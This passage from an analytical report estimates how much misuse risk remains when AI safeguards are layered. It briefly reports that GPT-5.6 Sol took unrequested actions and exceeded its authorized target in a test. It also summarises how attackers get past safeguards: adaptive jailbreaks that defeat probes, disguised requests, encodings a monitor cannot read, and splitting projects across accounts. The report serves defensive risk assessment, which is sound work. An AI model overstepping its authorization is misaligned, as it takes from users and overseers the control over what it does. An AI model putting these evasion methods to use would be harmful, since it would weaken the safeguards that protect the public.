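The good result for rules and judges has important limits. Nobody adapted the test actions to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after seeing another. On the third set, which covers cloud systems and other areas the rules did not target, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang also tested the checks on another team's collection of risky code. Every check missed most cases, and the failures of paired rules and judges were only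 about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

### Errors that language models share

Judges tend to make the same mistakes on other tasks too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, multiplying the error rates would give about 0.04 items that all nine got wrong, but all nine were wrong on 51. By Yang's measure, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

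Kohli uses a different measure, the number of *effective votes*. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and an average φ of 0.39, the result is 2.2. More judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The measure describes how much independent information a panel's vote contains, so it cannot replace the joint miss rate in a residual risk calculation.

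Other panels give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations that were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

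Suppose that the running example's two classifiers had these correlations, and that refusal training failed independently of them:

| Source of the correlation | φ | Both classifiers miss | All three layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, same model family | 0.53 | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Kohli, average of all pairs | 0.39 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| *SynthAVE*, different model families | 0.34 | 4.1% | 0.8% |

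Switching to a different model family would bring the example within its tolerance, but the joint miss rate would still be about four times the 0.2% expected if the classifiers failed independently. The correlations come from tasks that involved labelling sentences and products, so a developer would have to measure the correlation between its own classifiers on harmful attempts.

It's unclear how much of this overlap comes from difficult items. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and found that it explained little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty mattered much more, but they measured it by attacking a model. Some items may be easy for people but hard for every language model, and a test based on human disagreement could miss them.

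Using more accurate models may not make failures more independent. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that the more accurate ones tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The 60% figure covers only cases where both models failed and doesn't measure how often that happens, so it is not a φ and should not go into the formula for the joint miss rate.

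Models can share mistakes without flagging them as uncertain. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. On six of them, all four were wrong, and the models tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when asked again. The sample is small, but it suggests that sending only uncertain cases to a second model could miss some shared errors.

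### Layers that complement each other

Cunningham and colleagues give evidence of a more useful combination. They compared external classifiers, separate language models that read a conversation, with a *linear probe*, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already produced that activity.

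They tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around safeguards, excluding testers whose work had contributed to training. The scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either alone, while combining two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the classifiers, so similar training data did not prevent the two methods from picking up different signals.

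This is promising, but it doesn't justify multiplying the detectors' miss rates. Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between the detectors' scores, not between their misses. They also averaged the two scores to reach one decision, whereas in the running example each layer can block by itself. And they chose the weights for the average using the test data, which can make the result look better than it is, although equal weights did almost as well.

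This comparison also used attacks fixed in advance. When Alotaibi and Ahmed let an automated attack adapt to a probe on Vicuna-7B, the probe blocked none of the resulting prompts, even though it had blocked 89% of plain harmful requests. Their probe was simpler than Anthropic's and guarded a much weaker model, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a layer that complements another on fixed attacks may not do so once an attacker targets it.

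The text a layer checks may matter as much as how the layer works. Anthropic's earlier input classifier checked only the user's message and its output classifier checked only the answer, so both could miss harm that was recognizable only from the message and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that checks the answer in the context of the message. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair.

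The rate fell by about half, but testers found so few vulnerabilities that the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The comparison still shows that counting layers can be misleading, since one classifier that saw the whole conversation did at least as well in these tests as two that each saw half.

### Layers that rarely fail

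Two checks can be dependent even if a study finds no correlation between their failures. Yang tested for independence using the odds ratio, which is one check's odds of missing an action when the other misses it, divided by its odds when the other catches it. A value of 1 means no association. Yang decided in advance to accept a pair as independent if its odds ratio was clearly between 0.5 and 2, and none of the pairs of rules and judges met that standard. For one pair, the data were compatible with any odds ratio from 0.31 to 10.

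All four of these pairs passed a looser test that required φ to be below 0.30. Yang discarded that test because it also passed two judges that were clearly not independent, with an odds ratio of 8.5. The data support only the weaker statement that the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges.

The problem gets worse as layers improve, because testers can only detect correlation by comparing failures, and better layers fail less often. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment let through 3% of attacks on Vicuna-7B, and its correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11. These low correlations are weak evidence of diversity because the guard model had so few failures to compare. On Llama-2, where it let through about 1%, even repeated runs of the guard model did not correlate consistently with each other, with two comparisons giving values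 near zero and a third giving 0.70. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this kind of analysis works for weak safeguards but is of little use for strong ones, and they leave the problem unsolved.

The running example's classifiers miss often enough to make independence easy to test. Out of 1,000 representative attempts, about 10 would get past both classifiers if they failed independently, and about 50 would if φ were 0.44. If each classifier missed only 1% of attempts, the expected number of joint misses in 1,000 attempts would be 0.1 under independence and 1.1 with a φ of 0.1. Even with that correlation, a tester would have about a one in three chance of seeing no joint misses. Ruling out a φ of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 2,750 attempts without a joint miss.

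## Allowing for attackers who try repeatedly and adapt

A test can show that two layers fail independently only for the attacks it includes, and attackers can use others. Equipment faults happen by chance, but a person attacking a model looks for attacks that every safeguard misses and can try again after each failure.

OpenAI reports that, on its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one layer, but an attacker who tries several prompts will drop the ones that fail and keep using one that works. For that attacker, the layer's miss rate could soon be close to 100%.

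Attackers can also switch to another kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% of attacks from one automated search, but 19% of those from a language model that rewrote its own prompts, even though the second attack had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probability applies to deliberate attacks, which some security specialists doubt. Attackers may know exactly what they are doing, but the system's owner does not know when the next successful attack will come. The owner's probability expresses a strength of belief, since nobody can repeat the key events often enough to measure their frequency. Littlewood and Strigini accept that intent makes some difference. Once someone discovers a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it, whereas one pump breaking does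 not lead other pumps to break in the same way.

They illustrate the effect on redundancy with the internet's root name servers, which help computers find websites. There were 13 groups, and the system was meant to keep working if any one survived. Fires and floods at distant sites are almost independent, so they are extremely unlikely to take out all 13. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server faces 13 times the work. But if all the servers share a software flaw, attacking 13 takes hardly more effort than attacking one. And if corrupting a single server can subvert the whole set, extra servers only give the attacker more places to start.

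### When attackers choose the mix of attacks

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, because attackers control how common each category is. For two detectors, A and B, the calculation is

joint miss rate = sum over categories of (share of attacks × A's miss rate × B's miss rate)

This is exact if, within each category, at least one detector is equally likely to miss every attack.

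In the running example, the two classifiers' 10% miss rates could come from a test with two categories. The table assumes that the classifiers fail independently within each category and that refusal training misses 20% of whatever reaches it:

| Kind of attempt | Share of test | Each classifier misses | All three layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Disguised | 10% | 55% | 6% |
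| All attempts | 100% | 10% | 0.65% |

With this mix, the residual risk is 0.0065 severe events a year, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. If every attacker switches to disguised attempts, the risk rises to 0.06, six times the tolerance, even though no layer has changed. The risk stays within the tolerance only while disguised attempts make up less than about 16% of the total.

A cautious developer would therefore use the worst category's miss rate instead of the average. This avoids having to predict what attackers will choose, and it shows where an improvement would help. Making both classifiers perfect on plain attempts would leave the worst category at 6%. Cutting the output classifier's miss rate on disguised attempts from 55% to 9% would bring that category just below the required 1%. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for making each layer especially strong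 against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

Even the worst category in a test may understate the risk, because testers can only include attacks they have thought of. McKenzie and colleagues (2026) found that a safeguard pipeline held existing attacks to a 0% success rate on one dataset, but an attack that targeted its layers in stages succeeded 71% of the time.

### From requests to attempts

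The running example treats 0.002 as the share of attempts that get past every layer. If the tests used single requests, 0.002 is the miss rate per request and must be converted to a rate per attempt, as before. An attacker who makes 50 independent tries and needs one success gets through 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5%, of the time. That gives 0.095 severe events a year, almost ten times the tolerance. With 5 tries, the attacker gets through 1.0% of the time, which keeps the yearly rate just within the tolerance.

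Limiting attackers to 5 tries therefore reduces the risk about as much as adding a fourth layer that catches 90% of what the other three miss. Few new filters would do that well on requests that three layers have already missed. If a filter caught half of them, an attacker with 50 tries would still have a 4.9% chance of succeeding.

The formula treats every try as a fresh draw. Real tries may depend on each other in several ways, and all four patterns below give the same result in a test that allows each tester one request:

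| What determines success | 1 try | 5 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Who is asking: 0.2% of attackers always succeed and the rest never do | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Skill and chance: 2% of attackers succeed on a tenth of their tries and the rest never do | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Learning: the chance of success rises by 0.2 percentage points after each failure | 0.2% | 3.0% | 93% |

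The formula greatly overstates the risk if success depends only on who is asking, because 50 tries are then no better than one. It understates the risk if attackers learn, and even 5 tries are then too many. To find out which case applies, testers have to let the same person continue after a failure and record which try succeeds.

If an attacker doesn't learn between tries, the chance of at least one success in n tries is at most n times the chance of success on a single try, even if the tries aren't independent. Five tries at 0.2% each therefore give at most a 1.0% chance. This limit no longer holds if the attacker learns, because learning raises the chance of success on later tries.

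OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports success rates for both single and repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's internal test, 0.21% of individual queries led to a successful attack. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. But the 0.21% is not an attacker's overall chance of success, because it doesn't account for repeated attempts.

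The 15-attempt result does not determine the single-attempt rate either. If attempts were independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. If attacks succeeded every time in the same scenarios and never in the others, the single-attempt rate would be 8.5%.

To cause some harms, an attacker needs more than one answer from the model. OpenAI says it worries less about a single response getting past one layer of its biological safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. In the running example, needing two successes in 50 independent tries instead of one would cut the attacker's chance from 9.5% to about 0.5%. But a trick that works once may well work again, and if the first success always led to a second, the chance would return to 9.5%.

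### How limits on tries can fail

Like a ban, a limit on tries per account fails if the same person can return under another account. With ten accounts and five tries on each, an attacker still gets 50 tries. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes people who split a harmful project into individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Counting blocked requests on one account would miss this.

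Wrongly blocked requests also make a strict limit hard to enforce. If a stack blocks 1% of legitimate requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them will have about ten blocked. A rule that banned users after five blocked requests would ban many heavy users who had done nothing wrong. The developer could review accounts before banning them or count only the most serious requests, but either change would give real attackers more tries.

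Limits on individuals are even weaker when attackers share what they find. If the 200 attackers in the example each make 5 independent tries, they make 1,000 in total, and the chance that at least one try succeeds during the year is 86%. If a successful attacker publishes a method that works for everyone, others may need only one try. The risk then depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the problem.

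### Measuring effort instead of multiplying layers

A developer can measure how much work it takes to get past the whole system instead of multiplying miss rates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

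The example covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts first write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. A red team, which the developer pays to attack its own system, then tries to get useful answers to those requests from a model with its safeguards running together. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled as they spent more time.

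The red team faces refusal training and the classifiers together, so any weakness the two layers share reduces the time the red team needs to get past them. This makes it unnecessary to estimate a correlation between the layers.

The developer doesn't ban accounts during the main test, because repeated bans would interrupt the red team's search. Instead, the red teamers learn when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds time to their results for each ban. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer can also run a separate test of how it patches newly found jailbreaks.

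This separate credit can make up most of the total. Suppose a red teamer spends 10 hours finding a way through and would have lost four accounts to bans. If replacing an account takes 6 hours, the total is 34 hours, 24 of them from replacing accounts. If it takes half an hour, the total is 12 hours. The method does at least count the bans that each person's own attack would have caused, so it reflects that a stealthy attack both gets past the filters and avoids bans.

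OpenAI says it gave AISI's testers access to its biosecurity safeguards and disabled certain mitigations and enforcement so that they could probe parts of the system. Readers of such results need to know which protections were off and how those protections were later counted in the risk estimate.

### From hours to yearly risk

Clymer and colleagues convert effort into risk with what they call an uplift model. Like the inherent risk calculation, it multiplies attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. The difference is that the average chance of success combines two curves, one for how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of time and one for how much time different attackers are willing to spend. In symbols, it is

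∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how attackers' time is distributed.

Safeguards change p(t) by delaying it. If someone needs r requests and would make Q of them a day with the unprotected model, they reach a certain chance of success after r/Q days. With safeguards, they reach the same chance after r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards for those requests. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the harm expected with no assistant at all. (The paper's printed formula for the no-assistant case uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, apparently by mistake, so anyone copying it should substitute the curve for attackers without an assistant.)

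The running example shows how this replaces the joint miss rate. Assume that each attempt needs 50 requests, that an attacker makes two requests a day, and that all 200 attackers are willing to spend the 25 days this takes. Assume also that each extra 100 hours of work makes half of the remaining attackers give up. To reduce the risk from 1 severe event a year to 0.01, the safeguards must make all but two of the 200 give up. That takes about 664 extra hours of work per attacker, or 83 eight-hour days.

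The result depends heavily on how persistent attackers are. If it takes 200 extra hours for half of them to give up, instead of 100, the same 664 hours leaves 20 attackers. The residual risk is then 0.1 severe events a year, ten times the tolerance, even though the red team's measurements are the same.

### Correcting within a set time

The hypothetical developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below its threshold, and keeps the red team working after release. Red teamers may spend months searching for jailbreaks and may use ones that others publish or sell. If the developer predicts from their results that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary.

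They check it with a simulation in which a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across harmful requests, suddenly defeats the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. That result depends on attempts being slow. If attackers in the running example could cause harm immediately, a month of unrestricted access for everyone would add 1/12 (about 0.083) of a severe event, more than eight times the yearly tolerance.

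Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. They say the case is also difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The uplift model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, that a fixed number of independent attempts start evenly through the year, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. It also assumes that attackers send the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected model, and that they gain nothing from sending more than a fixed number of requests a day. Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

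That may be difficult in practice. For example, the simulation assumes that a newly released jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts. News of a working jailbreak could well lead to more attempts, so a cautious developer would have to add an estimate of the increase.

The choice of red team matters at least as much. The safety case requires red team members to be more competent on average than individual novices, to have at least the same resources, and to have good reasons to try hard. To motivate them, the hypothetical developer pays bonuses for successful attacks and excludes people who own shares in the company. But comparing averages is little help in assessing the risk from unusually capable attackers. The running example allows only two successful evaders out of 200, so two people who are much better than the red team could use up the whole allowance.

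The case also requires experts to show that the AI model could push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the chosen route. A finding that novices would give up does not cover a well-funded group that keeps trying, or an AI model that causes harm without a malicious user. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model.

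### How much effort current safeguards require

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the measurements such a safety case would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expected a novice to take far longer, but it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

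The newest published figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to an earlier configuration.

Progress on safeguards has been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a single model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer therefore can't use the biological figure to calculate the risk of another harm. AISI also found large differences between developers, and little relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to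 attack. It attributes stronger safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

Converting these hours into a joint miss rate requires the missing information about novices and how long they persist. Under the made-up assumption that half of the remaining attackers give up with every extra 100 hours, a 7-hour delay would reduce the risk by only about 5%. For the delay to reach the required 664 hours, a novice would have to take about 95 times as long as AISI's expert, or much of the delay would have to come from bans and other measures.

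The expert figures may understate how much work an attacker would need to do. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) unusual access, including to the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors. AISI also notes that an answer that breaks a company's rules may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use. But an attacker who obtains someone else's jailbreak may spend almost no time on it. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so measurements of effort may need to include computing costs as well as human time.

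## Allowing for capability that raises the risk and weakens the safeguards

A miss rate or a number of red-team hours applies to the model that the testers attacked, and developers replace their models every few months. Suppose that the next model in the running example makes a fully assisted attempt four times as likely to end in a severe outcome, 2% instead of 0.5%. The same 200 attempts now give an inherent risk of 4 severe events a year, so the required joint miss rate falls to a quarter of its old value:

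0.01 / 4 = 0.0025

If the three layers still fail independently at their old rates, their joint miss rate of 0.002 meets the new requirement, and the residual risk is 0.008 severe events a year.

But the new model may also be harder to guard. Suppose it raises every miss rate by half, to 15%, 15% and 30%:

0.15 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.00675

4 × 0.00675 = 0.027 severe events a year

That is nearly three times the tolerance. Either change alone would have been acceptable, since the higher inherent risk gives 0.008 and the weaker safeguards give 0.00675.

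If the inherent risk grows by a factor of g and the miss rate of each of n layers grows by a factor of h, the residual risk grows by a factor of g × hⁿ. Here that is 4 × 1.5³, or 13.5. Because of the exponent, a decline that affects every layer raises the residual risk more for a stack than for a single safeguard. A single safeguard that missed 0.2% of attempts would miss 0.3% after the same proportional rise, for a residual risk of 0.012. With the inherent risk at 4, the residual risk of the three-layer stack stays within the tolerance only if each miss rate rises by less than 8%.

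Capability then acts as a common cause, although it weakens the layers instead of disabling them. The layers can fail independently on each model and still get worse together from one model to the next. Yearly averages can hide this. If the developer runs the old model for six months and the new one for the next six, the average inherent risk is 2.5 and the average miss rates are 12.5%, 12.5% and 25%. Multiplying these averages gives a residual risk of 0.0098, just within the tolerance. The true figure is 0.0145, the average of 0.002 for the old model and 0.027 for the new one. It is higher because the safeguards were weakest when the inherent risk was highest.

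In Campos and colleagues' terms, a higher KRI threshold needs a stricter KCI threshold. The developer has to replace both the requirement, which has fallen from 1% to 0.25%, and the 0.2% measured on the old model, which no longer describes the safeguards in use. A developer that updates only the requirement will wrongly conclude that the new model passes.

### Why a better model may be harder to guard

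The protected model may understand things that a separate monitoring model does not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of an attacker who talks to a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't read.

A better model may also make disguised requests more useful to attackers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions under two disguises of the kind attackers use. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other, when guessing would give about 25%. An attacker who got past the classifiers with the second disguise would therefore have reached a much less useful model. If a later model loses less accuracy under the same disguise, the attack becomes more dangerous even though the classifiers catch the same requests as before.

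Safeguards against misalignment depend on the model in other ways. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, and lists more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade, for instance if models stopped reasoning in text that people can read. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely in hidden internal states will become dominant. Several of these changes could compound, and some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on.

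OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is better aligned and more resistant to jailbreaks, so a new model can weaken one safeguard while strengthening others.

### Newer models with stronger safeguards

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, refusal training's miss rate fell almost fivefold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. If the other layers still missed the same share of what reached them, that drop would more than offset a fourfold rise in inherent risk. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and they don't show whether the other layers' miss rates stayed the same.

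Models' tendency to overstep their instructions has both increased and decreased. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did so. In a later test, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

Anthropic's classifiers have improved across several models. Cunningham and colleagues counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

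| Safeguards | Protected model | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two such classifiers, the second checking what the first flags | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

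The rate fell by 73%, while the computation the safeguards used fell to 3.5% of its original level. The last row is based on a single vulnerability, so it is weak evidence by itself. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce an improvement that large about 5% of the time. The red team's questions and rewards also changed between tests. Anthropic had meanwhile rebuilt its classifiers on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Haiku 3.5, which may have helped them keep up with the models they protect.

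AISI's finding that capability has little to do with robustness comes from a public competition to attack AI models. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies says more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak using its automated toolkit. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It credits the stronger results to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. The figures assume a low-effort attacker, and an expert could probably find more jailbreaks.

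The assumption that every miss rate rises by half therefore best fits a developer that improves its model but neglects its safeguards. If a developer invests in both, its miss rates may fall, but it has to test the new model to find out.

### Which layers depend on the protected model

| Layer | What a new model changes |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | The layer itself, because it is part of the model |
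| Probe | The internal activity that it reads, so the developer must train a new probe |
| Monitor of the model's reasoning | How much the reasoning reveals |
| Output classifier | The answers that it screens |
| Input classifier | Nothing in the layer, but attackers may use disguises that the old model could not follow |
| Identity checks and bans | Little, unless the new model attracts different people |

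Results for separate classifiers carry over best from one model to another. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared guarded different models, but the researchers doubted that this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had shown that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

A separate classifier can still depend on the protected model because of how the layers are arranged. In Anthropic's newest system, the probe passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to the external classifier. If a new model made the probe less sensitive, the harmful exchanges it missed would never reach the classifier.

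A developer short of time can start with the layers that depend most on the model, such as refusal training. In the running example, if refusal training's miss rate rises from 20% to 30% and both classifiers stay at 10%, the joint miss rate rises to 0.3% and the residual risk to 0.012, which exceeds the limit.

### The audit risk model

Accountants were arguing about a similar problem in the early 1980s. An auditor looks for material misstatements, which are errors large enough to mislead people who rely on a company's accounts. The *audit risk model* estimates the risk that such an error gets past both the company and the auditor:

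audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises before any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. Detection risk is the only factor that the auditor controls, as the audit software vendor Fieldguide points out, so the auditor sets it to meet a target. If the target is 5%, the inherent risk is 50% and the control risk is 40%, the tests can miss at most

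0.05 / (0.50 × 0.40) = 25%

of material errors. If the inherent risk doubles to 100%, they can miss only 12.5%. The required joint miss rate works in the same way.

Critics objected that multiplying the factors implies they are independent. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, explain that ignoring the dependence can bias the estimate of audit risk. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) illustrates the problem with two firms that have identical controls but different inherent risks. The auditor should assign a higher control risk to the riskier firm because its controls have more errors to catch. If controls catch each error independently 90% of the time, a single error gets through 10% of the time, but at least one of five errors gets through 41% of the time. A single cause, such as aggressive management, can also raise both inherent risk and control risk.

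The multiplication is still correct if the auditor assesses control risk given the firm's inherent risk, just as conditional miss rates can be multiplied whether or not layers are independent. Auditors seem to do this. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *The Audit Risk Model*, asked experienced auditors to assess the risks in sequence and found that the auditors considered their earlier assessments when making later ones. Messier and Austen gave eight cases to 124 auditors, whose assessments of inherent and control risk were positively correlated. These experiments measured auditors' judgments, so they don't show how often real controls fail.

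American auditing standards kept the multiplication but restricted auditors' use of low figures for inherent risk. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, explains that SAS 39 implicitly set inherent risk at 100% because it was hard to quantify. Its successor, SAS 47, allowed a lower figure, but auditors had to use the maximum if evaluating the risk was not worth the effort.

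Leslie thought the newer formula allowed too little testing. In one example, the inherent risk is 25%, the company's controls miss 30% of material errors, and the auditor's review of whether the figures look plausible misses 40%. The product is already 3%, so an auditor with a 3% target could skip detailed testing.

Leslie's preferred formula gives the chance that the accounts contain a material error when the audit has found none. If P is the product of all the factors, that chance is

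P / (P + 1 − inherent risk)

An inherent risk of 75% and a P of 2.25% give 8.3%, so a clean audit is less reassuring when errors were likely to begin with. Residual risk does not need this correction because it is the expected harm from all attempts and is not conditional on a check finding nothing.

Leslie also argued that controls which prevent errors from arising belong with inherent risk, as identity checks do in the calculation for AI.

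According to Fieldguide, a more recent standard, SAS 145, requires auditors who do not test a company's controls to set control risk at the maximum. Srivastava's rule of crediting only tested controls would have the same effect if developers applied it again to each new model. If the developer in the running example had retested only the input classifier, and it still missed 10% of attempts, the entry would be "at most 0.4 a year", 40 times the tolerance.

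### Re-measuring, margins and rising requirements

Retesting the whole stack with each model gives the most direct answer, but stricter requirements take more attempts to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.25% takes 1,197 representative attempts with no misses, about four times as many as for 1%. A stack with a true miss rate of 0.2% would pass that test only about 9% of the time, so a developer needs either safeguards with a miss rate well below the limit or a much larger test that allows some misses.

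Capability can also rise between releases. AISI raised one model's score on its cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points just by giving it better instructions and tools. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend repeating capability tests at fixed intervals as well as after set increases in training compute. The tests also need to cover the version that users get. A configuration problem kept AISI from testing that version of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder.

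A safety margin can cover the time between tests. The original example has a fivefold margin, since the layers miss 0.2% of attempts and the limit is 1%. If the changes in the example happen steadily over a year and multiply the residual risk by 13.5, the margin lasts about seven months. If only the inherent risk grew, it would last about 14 months. To stay within the limit for the full year, the developer would need a starting joint miss rate of 0.074% or less. Setting a margin therefore requires forecasting how fast the risk will grow and how much the safeguards will weaken.

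The developer can also make the required KCI a curve, so that each level of capability has its own required joint miss rate. The table assumes that each doubling of inherent risk raises every miss rate by 22%, which matches the earlier example:

| Inherent risk (severe events a year) | Required joint miss rate | Forecast joint miss rate | Forecast residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.20% | 0.002 |
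| 2 | 0.5% | 0.37% | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.68% | 0.027 |
| 8 | 0.125% | 1.24% | 0.099 |

The safeguards would be good enough up to an inherent risk of 5 if their miss rates stayed fixed, but on this forecast they are good enough only up to about 2.4. The developer should therefore have stronger safeguards ready before inherent risk reaches that level.

OpenAI used a coarser version of this approach in August 2026, with a step instead of a curve. After deciding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it required its strictest security safeguards for all work on the model and paused many workloads that did not yet meet them.

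Campos and colleagues suggest using scaling laws, which predict how capability grows with training resources, to prepare safeguards before a model needs them. They still expect developers to measure the finished model's capability. Forecast miss rates also need to be checked by measurement, because the evidence does not show whether a new model's safeguards will be weaker or stronger. A developer can use these forecasts to plan, then test the new model and its safeguards together before release, with enough margin to last until the next test.

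## Carrying uncertainty through to the result

Even fresh tests only estimate the miss rates, and the estimate of inherent risk is usually rougher. If one mistake affects several factors, multiplying the best guesses does not cancel their errors.

Suppose one contractor tested both classifiers in the running example, and the developer doubts the test. The developer thinks both classifiers have the same miss rate, which is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. Its best guess for each is 10%, so multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 1%. But if the rate is 0%, nothing gets past both, and if it is 20%, 4% of attempts do. The average joint miss rate is therefore 2%, twice the product, even though the classifiers fail independently at either rate.

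The general rule for two layers that share an unknown rate is

expected joint miss rate = (mean rate)² + variance of the rate

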